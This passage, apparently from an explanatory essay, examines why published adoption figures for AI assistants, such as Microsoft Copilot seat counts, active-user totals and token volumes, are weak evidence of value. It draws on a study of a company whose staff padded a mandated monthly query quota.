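# Why adoption figures are weak evidence that an AI product is valuable

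## When use is evidence of value, and when it is not

An adoption figure is any published count of how many people or organisations have, pay for or use a product. Companies that sell AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language) publish many of these figures, and investors, employers and journalists often treat them as proof that the assistants are useful. They are sometimes right to, because people who spend their own money on a product month after month usually get something out of it. But a count also rises when an employer orders its staff to use a product, or when the product comes installed on a new phone, and it is then much weaker evidence of benefit.

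An AI product may be valuable even if its adoption figures are weak evidence of that. A compulsory textbook, for example, may be excellent even though its sales show very little about its quality.

### The kinds of adoption figure

Sign-ups and downloads count how many times people obtain a product. Google's Gemma models are small enough to run on a person's own device. In July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, the company's chief executive called them "hugely popular", citing more than 900 million downloads (Pichai, 2026). Someone who downloads a model, tries it once and deletes it adds as much to that total as someone who builds a business on it.

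A paid seat is a licence bought for one named worker, whether or not that worker uses it. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* reported more than 7 million seats for the workplace version of ChatGPT, up 40% in two months, alongside the count of paying organisations in its title. Sellers cite such numbers to show that businesses find the product worth buying. Counts of organisations are less precise than counts of seats, because a firm with five seats counts the same as a firm with fifty thousand. Pichai reported that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use Google's workplace AI platform, but that figure would be the same whether each company's whole workforce used it daily or only one department was trying it.

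An active user is someone who took a qualifying action in a given day, week or month, and the company decides which action qualifies. A longer period gives a larger number because it includes people who use the product less often. Companies usually cite active users to show that people find a product worth coming back to, but a person who opens an assistant once in a month counts as a monthly user, just like someone who works in it all day. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly active users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the earnings documents gave no figure for daily use or for paid AI subscribers.

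AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, which are also the unit of billing. Token counts measure volume, and companies offer them as a sign of how deeply customers use a product. Google's APIs, which let other software send requests to its models, went from processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in July to nearly 32 billion in October. Pichai described the July demand, together with a shortage of computing capacity, as "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption", which is a fair description of what tokens measure. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* made a much stronger claim. After citing 3 million weekly users of Codex, the company's programming assistant, and more than 15 billion tokens a minute, it said that AI "is now doing real work". When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported its explanation that "as people gain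 confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply."

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that people use a product because it does them good, which the figures do not show. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that Google made this assumption when it treated hours spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found there. But viewing hours rose with distrust of other media as well as with satisfaction. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, described how the measure had the side effect of favouring conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

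### Valuable to whom, and by how much

A product can benefit the person who uses it, the employer who pays for it or the company that sells it without benefiting all three. A worker whose AI assistant drafts the weekly report in ten minutes instead of an hour is better off, but whether the employer gains depends on how the worker uses the other fifty minutes and whether anyone needed the report. The seller can gain from use that does little for the worker or the employer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put revenue from advertisements in ChatGPT at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after their launch. That revenue benefits users by helping to pay for the free version, but advertisers pay for users' attention, which they can get even when users later regret the time they spent.

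Economists express the benefit to users in money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to have a product. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give the product up for a set time. *How much is social media worth?* defines consumer surplus as the difference between the most a consumer would pay and the price she pays.

Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month. Ana would pay up to $30 for it and Ben up to $22, so both subscribe. Ana's surplus is $10 and Ben's is $2, for a total of $12. Carla would pay at most $5, so she doesn't subscribe. Ana might want $40 to go without the assistant for a month, since people often want more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. If the company makes the assistant free, Carla joins and the total surplus rises to $30 + $22 + $5 = $57. Of the extra $45, $40 is money Ana and Ben no longer pay and $5 is Carla's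 surplus. The adoption figure shows only that the number of users rose from two to three.

This kind of surplus can be large. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate by Bapna, Jank and Shmueli that eBay's users gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total. Counting transactions does not measure this gain, because the count would have been the same if the median had been four cents.

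Researchers can ask people for these amounts in a survey, as *Valuing Mobile Health* did for a national digital health programme. Experiments with real money give stronger evidence, because survey answers don't commit people to anything. *How much is social media worth?* paid people to stop using Facebook, and researchers have since run similar experiments on AI assistants.

### What a choice reveals

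Most adoption figures come without any such measurement. Inferring value from use then depends on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If Ana could have either of two assistants at the same price and takes one, an observer can infer, without asking her, that she prefers it. This inference holds if she has real alternatives, knows enough about what she is choosing, would not be penalised for refusing, and pays for it herself.

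Using a product shows only that someone prefers it to the available alternatives. If an employer blocks every AI assistant but one, a worker who uses that one has shown that it is better than having none, but not how it compares with its rivals. The alternatives also determine how much users benefit from the product. If a free competitor does nearly the same job, users would lose little without the product, however many of them there are.

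People can also choose only on the basis of what they know. *Health impact assessment and cost‒benefit analysis*, a paper on food regulation, describes a way to measure the effect of missing information. Researchers record what people would pay for a food, tell them how it affects health, and record the amount again. New information could change how people value an AI assistant in the same way. A subscriber who relies on one for legal research, then discovers that some of the cases it cites do not exist, may decide that it is worth far less than the subscription price. Until then, that subscriber adds as much to the adoption figures as any other. Experience corrects such misjudgments when mistakes come to light quickly, but people may overvalue a product for years if its mistakes stay hidden.

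Some employers have a usage mandate, a rule that staff must use an AI tool, sometimes for a minimum amount. If a worker complies to avoid losing a bonus, their use shows that they value the bonus, but it isn't evidence that they value the tool.

Choosing to use a product shows that a person expected it to be worth at least what they gave up for it. For someone who opens a free assistant for a minute, that is only a minute of their time. Someone who pays $20 of their own money expected at least $20 of benefit, so one paying customer can be better evidence of value than many free users.

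Even where all four conditions hold, the inference can fail. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that behavioural research has found systematic patterns in people's choices that contradict welfare economics' long-held assumptions that preferences are consistent and do not shift with irrelevant features of the situation. These patterns have no plausible bearing on how well off people are. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* adds that preferences vary with framing and the number of options, which might mean that people construct them at the moment of choice. Moving a button in an app can therefore raise the number of users without changing how much each one benefits. This objection is strongest against a single free click and does little to explain why somebody would keep paying for two years.

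### One person buys and another uses

Workplace software routinely fails the condition about cost, because the employer pays for the seat and the worker who uses it pays nothing. OpenAI's business figures cover a million organisations that decided to pay and 7 million seats, mostly for workers who did not make that decision. Microsoft's seat counts for its Copilot assistant have the same problem.

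In a large firm, the people who decide to buy an AI assistant may not be the people who use it. A purchase shows that somebody in the firm expected the seats to be worth their price. That forecast was often made before most of the staff had tried the product, and a discount or a board eager to see an AI plan may have influenced it. Use is evidence about the workers, who got the product for free and might not have paid even $2 for it. A firm can keep buying seats that its staff ignore, and staff can enjoy a tool that does nothing for the firm's results.

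Renewal is better evidence of value than a first purchase if the buyer checked what the product had achieved before renewing. OpenAI reported that pilots, the small trials before a company-wide purchase, had become shorter because so many workers already knew ChatGPT from private use. That familiarity is an advantage because staff need less training, but a shorter pilot also gives the buyer less evidence of the product's value.

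### How weak is weak evidence?

Probability theory gives the phrase "weak evidence" an exact meaning. Take "valuable" to mean that an employer gains more from an assistant than it pays, and a "high figure" to mean that at least 80% of staff used it last month. The strength of the evidence is then the likelihood ratio:

P(high figure given valuable) ÷ P(high figure given not valuable)

We can update a belief that a product is valuable by expressing it as odds and multiplying by a ratio. The ratio is the probability of a high adoption figure if the product is valuable, divided by the probability of that figure if it is not. A 50% belief is odds of 1 to 1. If the high figure is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

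The probabilities here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that when people choose freely, a valuable assistant has a 60% chance of reaching a high adoption figure, and one without value has a 10% chance, since a few such products catch on through fashion or curiosity. A high figure is then 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times as likely if the assistant is valuable, so even odds that it is valuable become 6 to 1, and the belief rises from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%. Under a mandate nearly everyone complies, so the chances might be 95% and 85%. The ratio is then about 1.12, and the belief rises from 50% to about 53%.

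| | Free choice | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| P(high figure given valuable) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| P(high figure given not valuable) | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.12 |
| Belief after a high figure, starting from 50% | 86% | 53% |
| Belief after a low figure, starting from 50% | 31% | 25% |

The bottom row shows that low use is still informative under a mandate. When staff avoid a tool despite an order to use it, something is probably wrong, and the belief falls by half. High use under a mandate barely changes the belief, so a reader who already had good reason to be 80% sure that the assistant was valuable would end at about 82%.

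Publishing more figures of the same kind does not help much. Three high figures under the mandate, each with a ratio of 1.12, would raise a 50% belief that the product is valuable to only about 58% if they were independent, and they would not be, because the same order produced all three. A reader may well dispute the 0.85 probability of a high figure when the product does no good, and that is the right number to argue about. If the employer hardly enforces its rule, the probability of a high figure might be 0.8 if the product is valuable and 0.4 if it is not, which gives a ratio of 2 and a belief of 67%.

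### Where adoption figures are strong

Consumer subscriptions come close to meeting the four conditions. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That total includes both personal and business plans, and OpenAI has not said how many subscribers each has. The February figure of more than 50 million covered only consumer plans, so each subscriber it counts is better evidence that users themselves expect to benefit. That figure may even understate the benefit, because ChatGPT has a free version. A subscription shows only that the paid version is worth the extra money, and a person who declines to pay may still value the free one highly.

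Repeated use is stronger evidence of value, because people who come back know what they are getting. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reported that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The increase in messages is better evidence than the increase in tasks, because a running total of tasks tried can never go down. But it would be weaker evidence if the average excluded people who had stopped using the product by then.

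A plain count is the right measure for some purposes, such as gauging reach, computing load or exposure to risk. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* cites more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses to show that the company's new features have a direct route to customers, and that holds whether or not those customers benefit. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute come to about 46 trillion a day, and its engineers must provide chips and electricity for all of them, useful or not. If a fault in an assistant harmed one user in a million each week, a product with 1.2 billion weekly users would harm 1,200 people a week, and people whose employers required them to use it would be as exposed as those who chose it.

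## Establish what was counted

To understand an adoption figure, readers need to know what a person had to do to count as active, over what period, on which products, out of how many people, and from what base the number grew. Microsoft's figures for Copilot, its AI assistant, are useful for practicing these checks. The company gives investors new figures every quarter, and critics have responded with their own, which need the same checks.

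Copilot is the name of several Microsoft products. Businesses subscribe to Microsoft 365 for programs such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for those programs, which employers buy as an add-on for named workers. Copilot Chat is a more limited assistant included with Microsoft 365 at no extra charge. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code, and Microsoft has other Copilots for security teams, hospitals and consumers.

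### Who counts as active

Microsoft (2025) told investors in October that its "family of Copilots" had passed 150 million monthly active users. It did not say what a person had to do to count as active. Suppose in one month 100 workers open a Copilot panel, 60 of them type a question and 30 use the answer in their work. The product then has 100, 60 or 30 active users, depending on which action qualifies.

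Definitions of an active user also change. In March, Microsoft (2025) told employers' software administrators that the usage report for Copilot Chat would begin to include people who used it in Teams and Outlook, and that the number of active users might change. An employer's count could therefore have jumped that April without any change in how its staff used the product.

The length of the period matters just as much. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that customers now took days instead of months to reach "high usage", meaning that more than 80% of a customer's users were active in a month. A worker can count as active by using Copilot once that month.

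ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days* shows that a high monthly figure can include people who rarely use the product. ACORD, a standards body for the insurance industry, found that 92 of its 93 staff with access, or 98.9%, had been active. Over 28 days, 23 of them used Copilot on five days or fewer, and only 16 used it on more than fifteen. ACORD grouped staff into bands by the number of days they used Copilot, so the total can only be estimated, at between 717 and 1,091 days of use. The period had about 20 working days, or about 1,860 across 93 people, so between 39% and 59% of them used Copilot on an average working day. A good part of the staff therefore used it regularly, but the daily share was well below the monthly 98.9%.

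Monthly use can be much higher than weekly use. If 80 of a company's 100 workers each use an assistant in only one week of a four-week month, with 20 using it each week, monthly use is 80% and weekly use is 20%.

Microsoft's claim about speed adds little. When a customer passes 80% within days of getting Copilot, most of its staff have tried the product, but they have not had time to form a habit or give up. Speed can also be measured only for customers that reach 80%. If two customers in ten got there in five days and the other eight never did, the average would still be five days. Microsoft did not say what share of its customers reach 80%.

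Better measures exist. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced reports that show employers how many prompts, or requests, their licensed staff send to Copilot and how many days each person is active. Similar reports, announced in August (Microsoft, 2025), cover people who use Copilot Chat without a paid licence. Microsoft also tracks its own staff's weekly and daily use by role, organisation and region. An employer deciding whether to renew can therefore look up its own workers' active days, and Microsoft could publish the typical number of active days per paid seat.

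### Which products

The 150 million figure covered assistants for office work, coding, security, science, health care and consumers. On the same call, Microsoft also reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products. Directions on Microsoft (2025) pointed out that Microsoft gave no sales figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant it most wanted large employers to buy.

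The first such figure came in January, when Microsoft (2026) reported 15 million paid seats. Seats had been growing, so there were presumably no more than 15 million in October. Even if every seat was in use, at least 135 million of the 150 million users came from other Copilots. GitHub Copilot had 26 million users by Microsoft's count, and "tens of millions" of people used Copilot Chat. Microsoft did not say whether someone who used GitHub Copilot at work and the consumer app at home counted once or twice.

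The family total is a reasonable measure of how far Microsoft's assistants reach, but it is nearly useless to an employer that wants to know whether Microsoft 365 Copilot is worth its price, because at least nine-tenths of it comes from other products.

A company can also change which products it counts from one figure to the next. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that daily users of Microsoft 365 Copilot had increased tenfold in a year. In October, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its chief executive Satya Nadella described a redesign that joined the business and consumer versions, and shortly afterwards reported that daily users of "Copilot" had increased more than fivefold in a year. If the October count includes consumers, the two growth rates are not directly comparable.

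### Out of how many people

Paid seats are the clearest of Microsoft's Copilot figures because they cover one product and somebody pays for each seat. Microsoft reported 15 million in January, more than 20 million in April (Microsoft, 2026), and more than 30 million in July.

The usual comparison is with all paid business seats for Microsoft 365 itself, which numbered more than 450 million in January. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, put them at 470 million in October. Microsoft gave only a growth rate that month, 5% over the year, which is consistent with Redmond's figure because nine months of growth at that rate would take 450 million to about 467 million. July's 30 million is 6.7% of 450 million and 6.4% of 470 million.

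| Earnings call | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | Share of 450 million | Share of 470 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | not given | | |
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| April 2026 | over 20 million | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| October 2026 | not given | | |

Copilot seats doubled in six months while Microsoft 365 seats grew by a few per cent, so employers were clearly buying Copilot. But in July, more than 93 per cent of Microsoft 365 seats had no paid Copilot.

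Whether that is a poor result depends on how many of those workers could use Copilot. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has repeatedly attributed the growth in Microsoft 365 seats mainly to small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff. If only half of the 450 million seats belonged to people who spend their day at a computer, and those people held all the Copilot seats, about 13% of them would have Copilot.

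Critics' best-known figure, 3.3%, comes from the January numbers. Foley (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, divided 15 million by 450 million and correctly described the result as a share of all commercial customers. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot*, citing The Register, presented it as the share of Copilot Chat users who pay. But the 450 million are the people who could use Copilot Chat, and many of them may never have opened it.

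Microsoft said in January that it had "multiples more" Copilot Chat users than paid seats. If it had three times as many, or 45 million, then 25% of users (15 million of 60 million) were paying. With ten times as many, the share would be 9%. For 3.3% to be right, 435 million people would have to use Chat without paying, 29 times the number of paid seats.

Windows Report's *Ex-Microsoft Executive Says Copilot Adoption Is Far Lower Than Expected* relayed a claim that fewer than 3% of paying users "actively use" Copilot, and supported it with the same seat numbers. Seat numbers cannot show how many people actively use Copilot, because some people with a licence never open it and many people without one use Copilot Chat. Such ratios also go out of date quickly. In early July, Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) correctly put paid adoption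 at under 4.5%, and three weeks later Microsoft's new total raised it to 6.7%.

A more damaging claim is that most paid seats go unused. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* reported that "enterprise surveys" put weekly use among licensed staff at 20% to 30%. It multiplied those percentages by 20 million seats to get 4 to 6 million weekly users, so the user count is not separate evidence. The article credited the percentages to "a new report" without naming the surveys, and their origin remains untraced. Without the surveys, nobody can check who answered, when, or what counted as use.

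The range could still be right, since weekly use of 20% is possible even at a customer that meets Microsoft's definition of high usage. At ACORD, however, average weekly use would be about 58% even if each person's active days fell in as few working weeks as possible. ACORD is one small organisation and cannot represent 30 million seats, so the share of paid seats in weekly use is unknown outside Microsoft.

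Large totals need to be divided by both people and time. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that employees of the accounting firm PwC had interacted with Microsoft 365 Copilot more than 30 million times in six months, and that PwC had over 200,000 seats. That comes to about 150 interactions per seat, or six a week. But PwC had added 155,000 of those seats in the latest quarter. If the other 45,000 or so produced all the interactions, they averaged about 670 each, or 26 a week. The true average is somewhere between six and 26 interactions a week.

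Averages per user are also hard to interpret, because they leave out people who have stopped using the product. Microsoft reported in July that conversations per Copilot user had nearly doubled in a year. If five users have 20 conversations a month and another five have two, the average is 11. If the five light users then quit, the average rises to 20, although nobody is using the product more. This may not be what happened with Copilot, which was gaining seats fast. New users often use a product lightly, which would have pulled the average down. Conversations per paid seat would settle the question, because that average would still include people who had stopped.

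The denominator is also the problem with Nadella's statement in July that Copilot's "average weekly engagement is on par with Outlook and Teams". In April the comparison had been with Outlook alone. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* observed that Nadella gave no figure. He also did not explain what engagement meant. Suppose 100 workers have both Outlook and Copilot, and 95 use Outlook and 25 use Copilot, in each case on five days a week. Engagement per user is five days for both programs, but averaged over all 100 workers it is 4.75 days for Outlook and 1.25 for Copilot. If Microsoft instead meant the share of seat holders who use each program in a week, the statement would be strong evidence that Copilot has become routine, since few office workers go a week without email.

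### Growing from what base

A tenfold increase in daily users could take a product from 100,000 to 1 million or from 1 million to 10 million. Microsoft gave no starting number for the tenfold rise it reported in January 2026, or for the fivefold rise in October. The day after the July call, Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) added that the number of people using several Copilot features had grown "by triple digits", which could mean anything from a doubling to a nearly elevenfold rise.

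Other disclosures sometimes narrow the range. In July, Microsoft said that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had increased more than sevenfold in a year. With 30 million seats in total, there could be at most 600 such customers, and so at most about 85 a year earlier. By the end of the July call, Microsoft had named about 20 customers that had bought, committed to or were rolling out that many seats, 14 of them on that call, which suggests there were at least about three a year earlier. The reported increase could therefore be a rise from 3 customers to 21 or from 85 to nearly 600.

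Microsoft also raised the threshold. In January it counted customers with more than 35,000 seats, and from April it counted only those with more than 50,000. Raising a threshold is reasonable when customers are placing bigger orders, but a company that can choose its threshold can also choose the one that gives the best multiple.

A growth rate is easy to attach to the wrong quantity. Microsoft said in January that the number of Copilot seats added in the quarter was up more than 160% on the year before. Windows Central's *Only 3.3 percent of Microsoft 365 users pay for Copilot* and TechRadar both reported this as growth in the total of 15 million seats. Microsoft had not said how fast the total grew.

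Additions can at least be checked against the totals, and Microsoft's are consistent with them. In April, Microsoft reported that additions had risen 250% in a year, to 3.5 times their earlier level. The total had grown from 15 million to just over 20 million, so the quarter's additions were about 5 million, and those of a year earlier were about 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4 million. In July, Microsoft reported that additions had more than doubled from the previous quarter, which fits the increase of about 10 million that had taken the total past 30 million.

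Microsoft did not update its seat total in October 2026. When an analyst asked about it, Hood confirmed that there was no update and said Microsoft had talked about "momentum in revenue and usage" (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*). Microsoft instead told investors that daily users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter and that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports a third growth rate, a 75% rise in the number of customers using credits under Copilot's usage-based billing. None of the three rates was given with the underlying number of users or customers.

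A missing total does not prove that sales went badly. Microsoft hadn't published a total before January either, and Hood said that Copilot revenue was growing faster than before. The company had also begun selling Copilot inside a larger package, E7, which may make separate seat counts less useful to it. But Hood also reported weaker sales of some standard Microsoft 365 subscriptions, and companies are more likely to volunteer a number when it makes them look good. Revenue can't substitute for the missing total, because the 17% rise in Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release covers email and Word as well as Copilot. The latest known total is therefore the one from July, and anyone who uses it for a ratio should give its date.

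### Tokens and running totals

Some published figures do not count current users. Foundry is Microsoft's platform for companies that build their own AI applications. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that the number of Foundry customers processing tokens at a rate of one trillion a year had quadrupled, but it did not say how many there were. In January it had counted more than 250 customers on track to process a trillion tokens that year, and in April more than 300.

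A trillion tokens could come from 50,000 employees who each use 20 million a year. They could also come, with almost no people involved, from one automated system that reads 100 million documents of 10,000 tokens each, whether or not anyone looks at the results.

Token counts also rise when software does a job inefficiently. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may reread its earlier work at every step. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and adds 1,000 at each step. It reads 60,000 tokens if it finishes in five steps, but 390,000 if it takes 20 steps to reach the same result. The extra 330,000 tokens don't benefit the customer, who may have to pay for them.

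On the same July call, Nadella praised a new coding model because programmers accepted more of its suggestions while the median number of tokens fell by 10%. If every customer switched to such a model and did the same work, Microsoft's token count would fall and its customers would benefit. In October he told analysts that Microsoft did not want customers to buy too much and feel they were "token maxing", or running up tokens for their own sake. A large token bill shows that a company was willing to pay for something, and is better evidence of that than the token count.

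Like OpenAI's count of tasks tried, a running total of everyone who has ever used a product can never fall. If two million new people tried an assistant every month and nine in ten never came back, it would have 50 million all-time users after 25 months, but only about 7 million would be active.

Microsoft said in July 2026 that GitHub Copilot "now has 50 million users", up from 26 million in October 2025. It gave no period, so the number may include everyone who has ever used the product. If so, 24 million more people tried GitHub Copilot in nine months, but the total does not show how many of the first 26 million still use it. GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026. In October 2025, Nadella said that one of the models inside GitHub Copilot had 3 million users "last month alone", which is more informative because a monthly figure would fall if programmers stopped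 using the model.

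## Check whether people were required to use it

Some employers require their staff to use AI assistants, so even a carefully defined count of active users can show little about value. Inferring value from use assumes that people chose to use the product, and a usage mandate removes that choice.

### Use as a measure of success

Researchers who study information systems, the software and databases that organisations run on, faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Information Systems Success*, DeLone and McLean (1992) sorted the field's many measures of success into six categories: system quality, information quality, use, user satisfaction, effects on individuals, and effects on the organisation. Of the studies they reviewed, 27 measured how many hours, how often or how extensively people used a system.

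Seddon (1997), in *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model*, objected that "use" had several meanings in this scheme, most of them unrelated to success. One is future behavior that a researcher wants to predict, such as whether staff will use a system next year. Another is a step that has to come before any benefit, but a worker can use a system without gaining anything from it.

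Seddon argued that unused systems fail because they provide no benefits, so the benefits are what matter. He was replying to the many researchers who had reasoned that heavily used systems must be successes because unused ones are failures. He concluded that hours or frequency of use can stand in for benefit "for voluntary use, of similar systems, by similarly skilled users".

All three conditions matter for AI assistants. Workers who are free to stop using a tool will usually stop when it no longer helps, but those required to use it will continue. Skill matters because an experienced user may need two requests to get a usable letter while a beginner needs ten, so the person who benefits less adds five times as much to the usage count. And if a system is meant to save time, as Seddon pointed out, more hours of use are a sign of less success.

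In most studies of voluntary adoption, people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested this in a bank whose staff had to use the system, and found that this pattern changed. A literature review, *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, concluded that usage under a mandate may not reflect how people really feel about a system. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* found that stockbrokers took an increasingly negative view of a system they had to use.

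Workers who are required to send an AI assistant a certain number of requests can comply without getting any work done. This was often not true of older compulsory software. For example, a clerk who has to record invoices in the company's accounting system may use it reluctantly, but each invoice still gets recorded.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on an AI mandate comes from a large Chinese medical-device company, which Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the pseudonym MedTech Corp in *When Less Is More*. They had the text and time of every query its staff sent, so they could examine more than the number of queries.

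On 1 March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to its roughly 5,000 employees outside production. The assistant was built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and adapted to the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. Yet by the end of March only 14.8% of the employees had sent it a query.

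On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share who had ever used the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The company could truthfully have announced that the number of users had quadrupled in three months.

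But among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Their totals would have varied more if they had used it whenever it helped. Gong, Li and Pu add in a case note on the same company that the first warning applied only below 180 queries, so staff clustered at the 200 set by the order even though they could have stopped 20 queries earlier without a warning.

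Queries also surged at the end of the month, from about 3% of the month's total per working day in the first half to between 7% and 8% in the last few days. The surge shrank when the company later lowered the target, which some office work piling up at month-end would not explain.

Gong and colleagues counted a query as low-quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent earlier in the month, or if it was personal or unrelated to work. By that definition, 31% of queries were low-quality. An AI model classified each query as related to work or not, and its labels closely matched those of three people who read a random sample of 1,000 queries.

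The true amount of gaming, meaning activity that workers produce to meet a target without the intended benefit, could be higher or lower than 31%. The test for repetition missed employees who reworded a pointless question, or who asked a sensible question about work and ignored the answer. But the 31% may also include people who repeated a question because the first answer was poor, and personal queries that would have happened anyway. Repetition was concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that poor answers were not the main reason for it.

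These findings describe what happened under the quota of 200. They don't measure the effect of introducing it, because every branch got the order on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Some of the 59.1% would presumably have tried a new tool by June without any order. If every month had brought in as many new users as March did, the total would have reached 59.2%. Adoption without the order would probably have been lower than that, since the keenest people usually come first. April brought in more than twice as many new users as March, so the order very probably sped up first use, but nobody can say how many employees would not have tried the tool without it.

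Even after three months of compulsory use, about four in ten employees had not sent a query, so an outsider who hears of a mandate cannot assume that everyone obeyed it.

### What happened when the company lowered the quota

Branches told headquarters that staff found the target of 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to reach. In July headquarters cut it to 100, without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches that Gong and colleagues analysed, 19 adopted the new target at once, eight adopted it between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old one at the end of the year.

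Some branches switched to the lower target while others were still on the old one, which made it possible to estimate the effect of the change. Suppose staff in a branch that switched went from 110 queries a month to 70, while staff in branches still on the old target went from 105 to 95 over the same months. Queries fell by 40 in the first group and by 10 in the second. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the lower target accounts for the remaining 30. Gong and colleagues made this comparison for every branch and month, allowing for lasting differences between individual employees.

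The method fails if the branches that switched were already following a different trend. Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. Trends were similar before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it would switch. In branches that had not switched, many people kept sending about 200 queries, so the old target was still in force there.

| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
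|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other queries, related to work | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +15% |

Query volume fell by 30% of its average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The change in useful-looking queries was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data are consistent with a loss of up to 14 a month. When Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, useful-looking queries fell by 8.7, and repeated or off-task queries still made up 73% of the total fall.

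The average combines two groups that responded differently. Employees who had come within 20 queries of the old target in at least one month cut their use by about 59 queries, and roughly a third of the queries they cut were related to work and not repeated. Everyone else sent almost the same number of queries as before, so an adoption figure would have shown almost no change, but about 13 fewer of their queries were low-quality and 14 more looked useful.

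Sales are the closest thing in the study to a measure of benefit. Gong and colleagues had monthly results for more than 500 sales employees in eight branches, and sales rose by about 7% where the target fell. The estimate stays close to 7% when any one branch is left out. But with only eight branches, the true effect could be anywhere from barely positive to twice the estimate.

It is also unclear why sales rose so much. Gong and colleagues compared the same employees in different months and found that 100 more low-quality queries were associated with about 2.5% lower sales, and 100 more useful-looking ones with about 1.8% higher sales. The lower target removed about 28 low-quality queries per salesperson, which at that rate would raise sales by 0.7%, a tenth of the measured effect. The rest may come from an easier end of the month, better use of the remaining queries, or chance. The researchers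 could not separate these explanations, and they did not observe whether employees used the answers.

The effects in the table are causal estimates. The links between types of query and sales are only correlations. A salesperson with a promising customer may have more good questions to ask. The fall in the share of low-quality queries, from 31% under the old target to 18% under the new one, and the spike at 200 are also descriptive. But the spike moved to 100 as each branch switched targets, and it is hard to think of anything except the target that would cause that.

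Use and benefit moved in opposite directions. In the autumn of 2025, a manager who looked only at the number of queries would have concluded that the assistant was failing in the branches where sales were rising.

The study does not show that the assistant was useless or that 100 was the right target. No branch dropped the requirement altogether, so the study gives no estimate of what would have happened without one.

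### Why targets produce gaming

Gong and colleagues trace the problem to two older works. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, while Hoping for B" collected examples of organisations making this mistake. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or none.

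Suppose an employer gives Elena, a saleswoman, an AI assistant. Her tasks are to send it queries, which her employer can count, and to work out where it would help her, which her employer can't see. A good query takes her 3 minutes and saves 10, a net gain of 7. A query sent only to raise her count takes 1 minute and saves nothing. She already knows of 20 good uses a month and, with some thought, could find all 60 that her job offers.

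| | Good queries | Padding | Queries counted | Minutes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 20 | 0 | 20 | +140 |
| Target of 60, Elena finds new uses | 60 | 0 | 60 | +420 |
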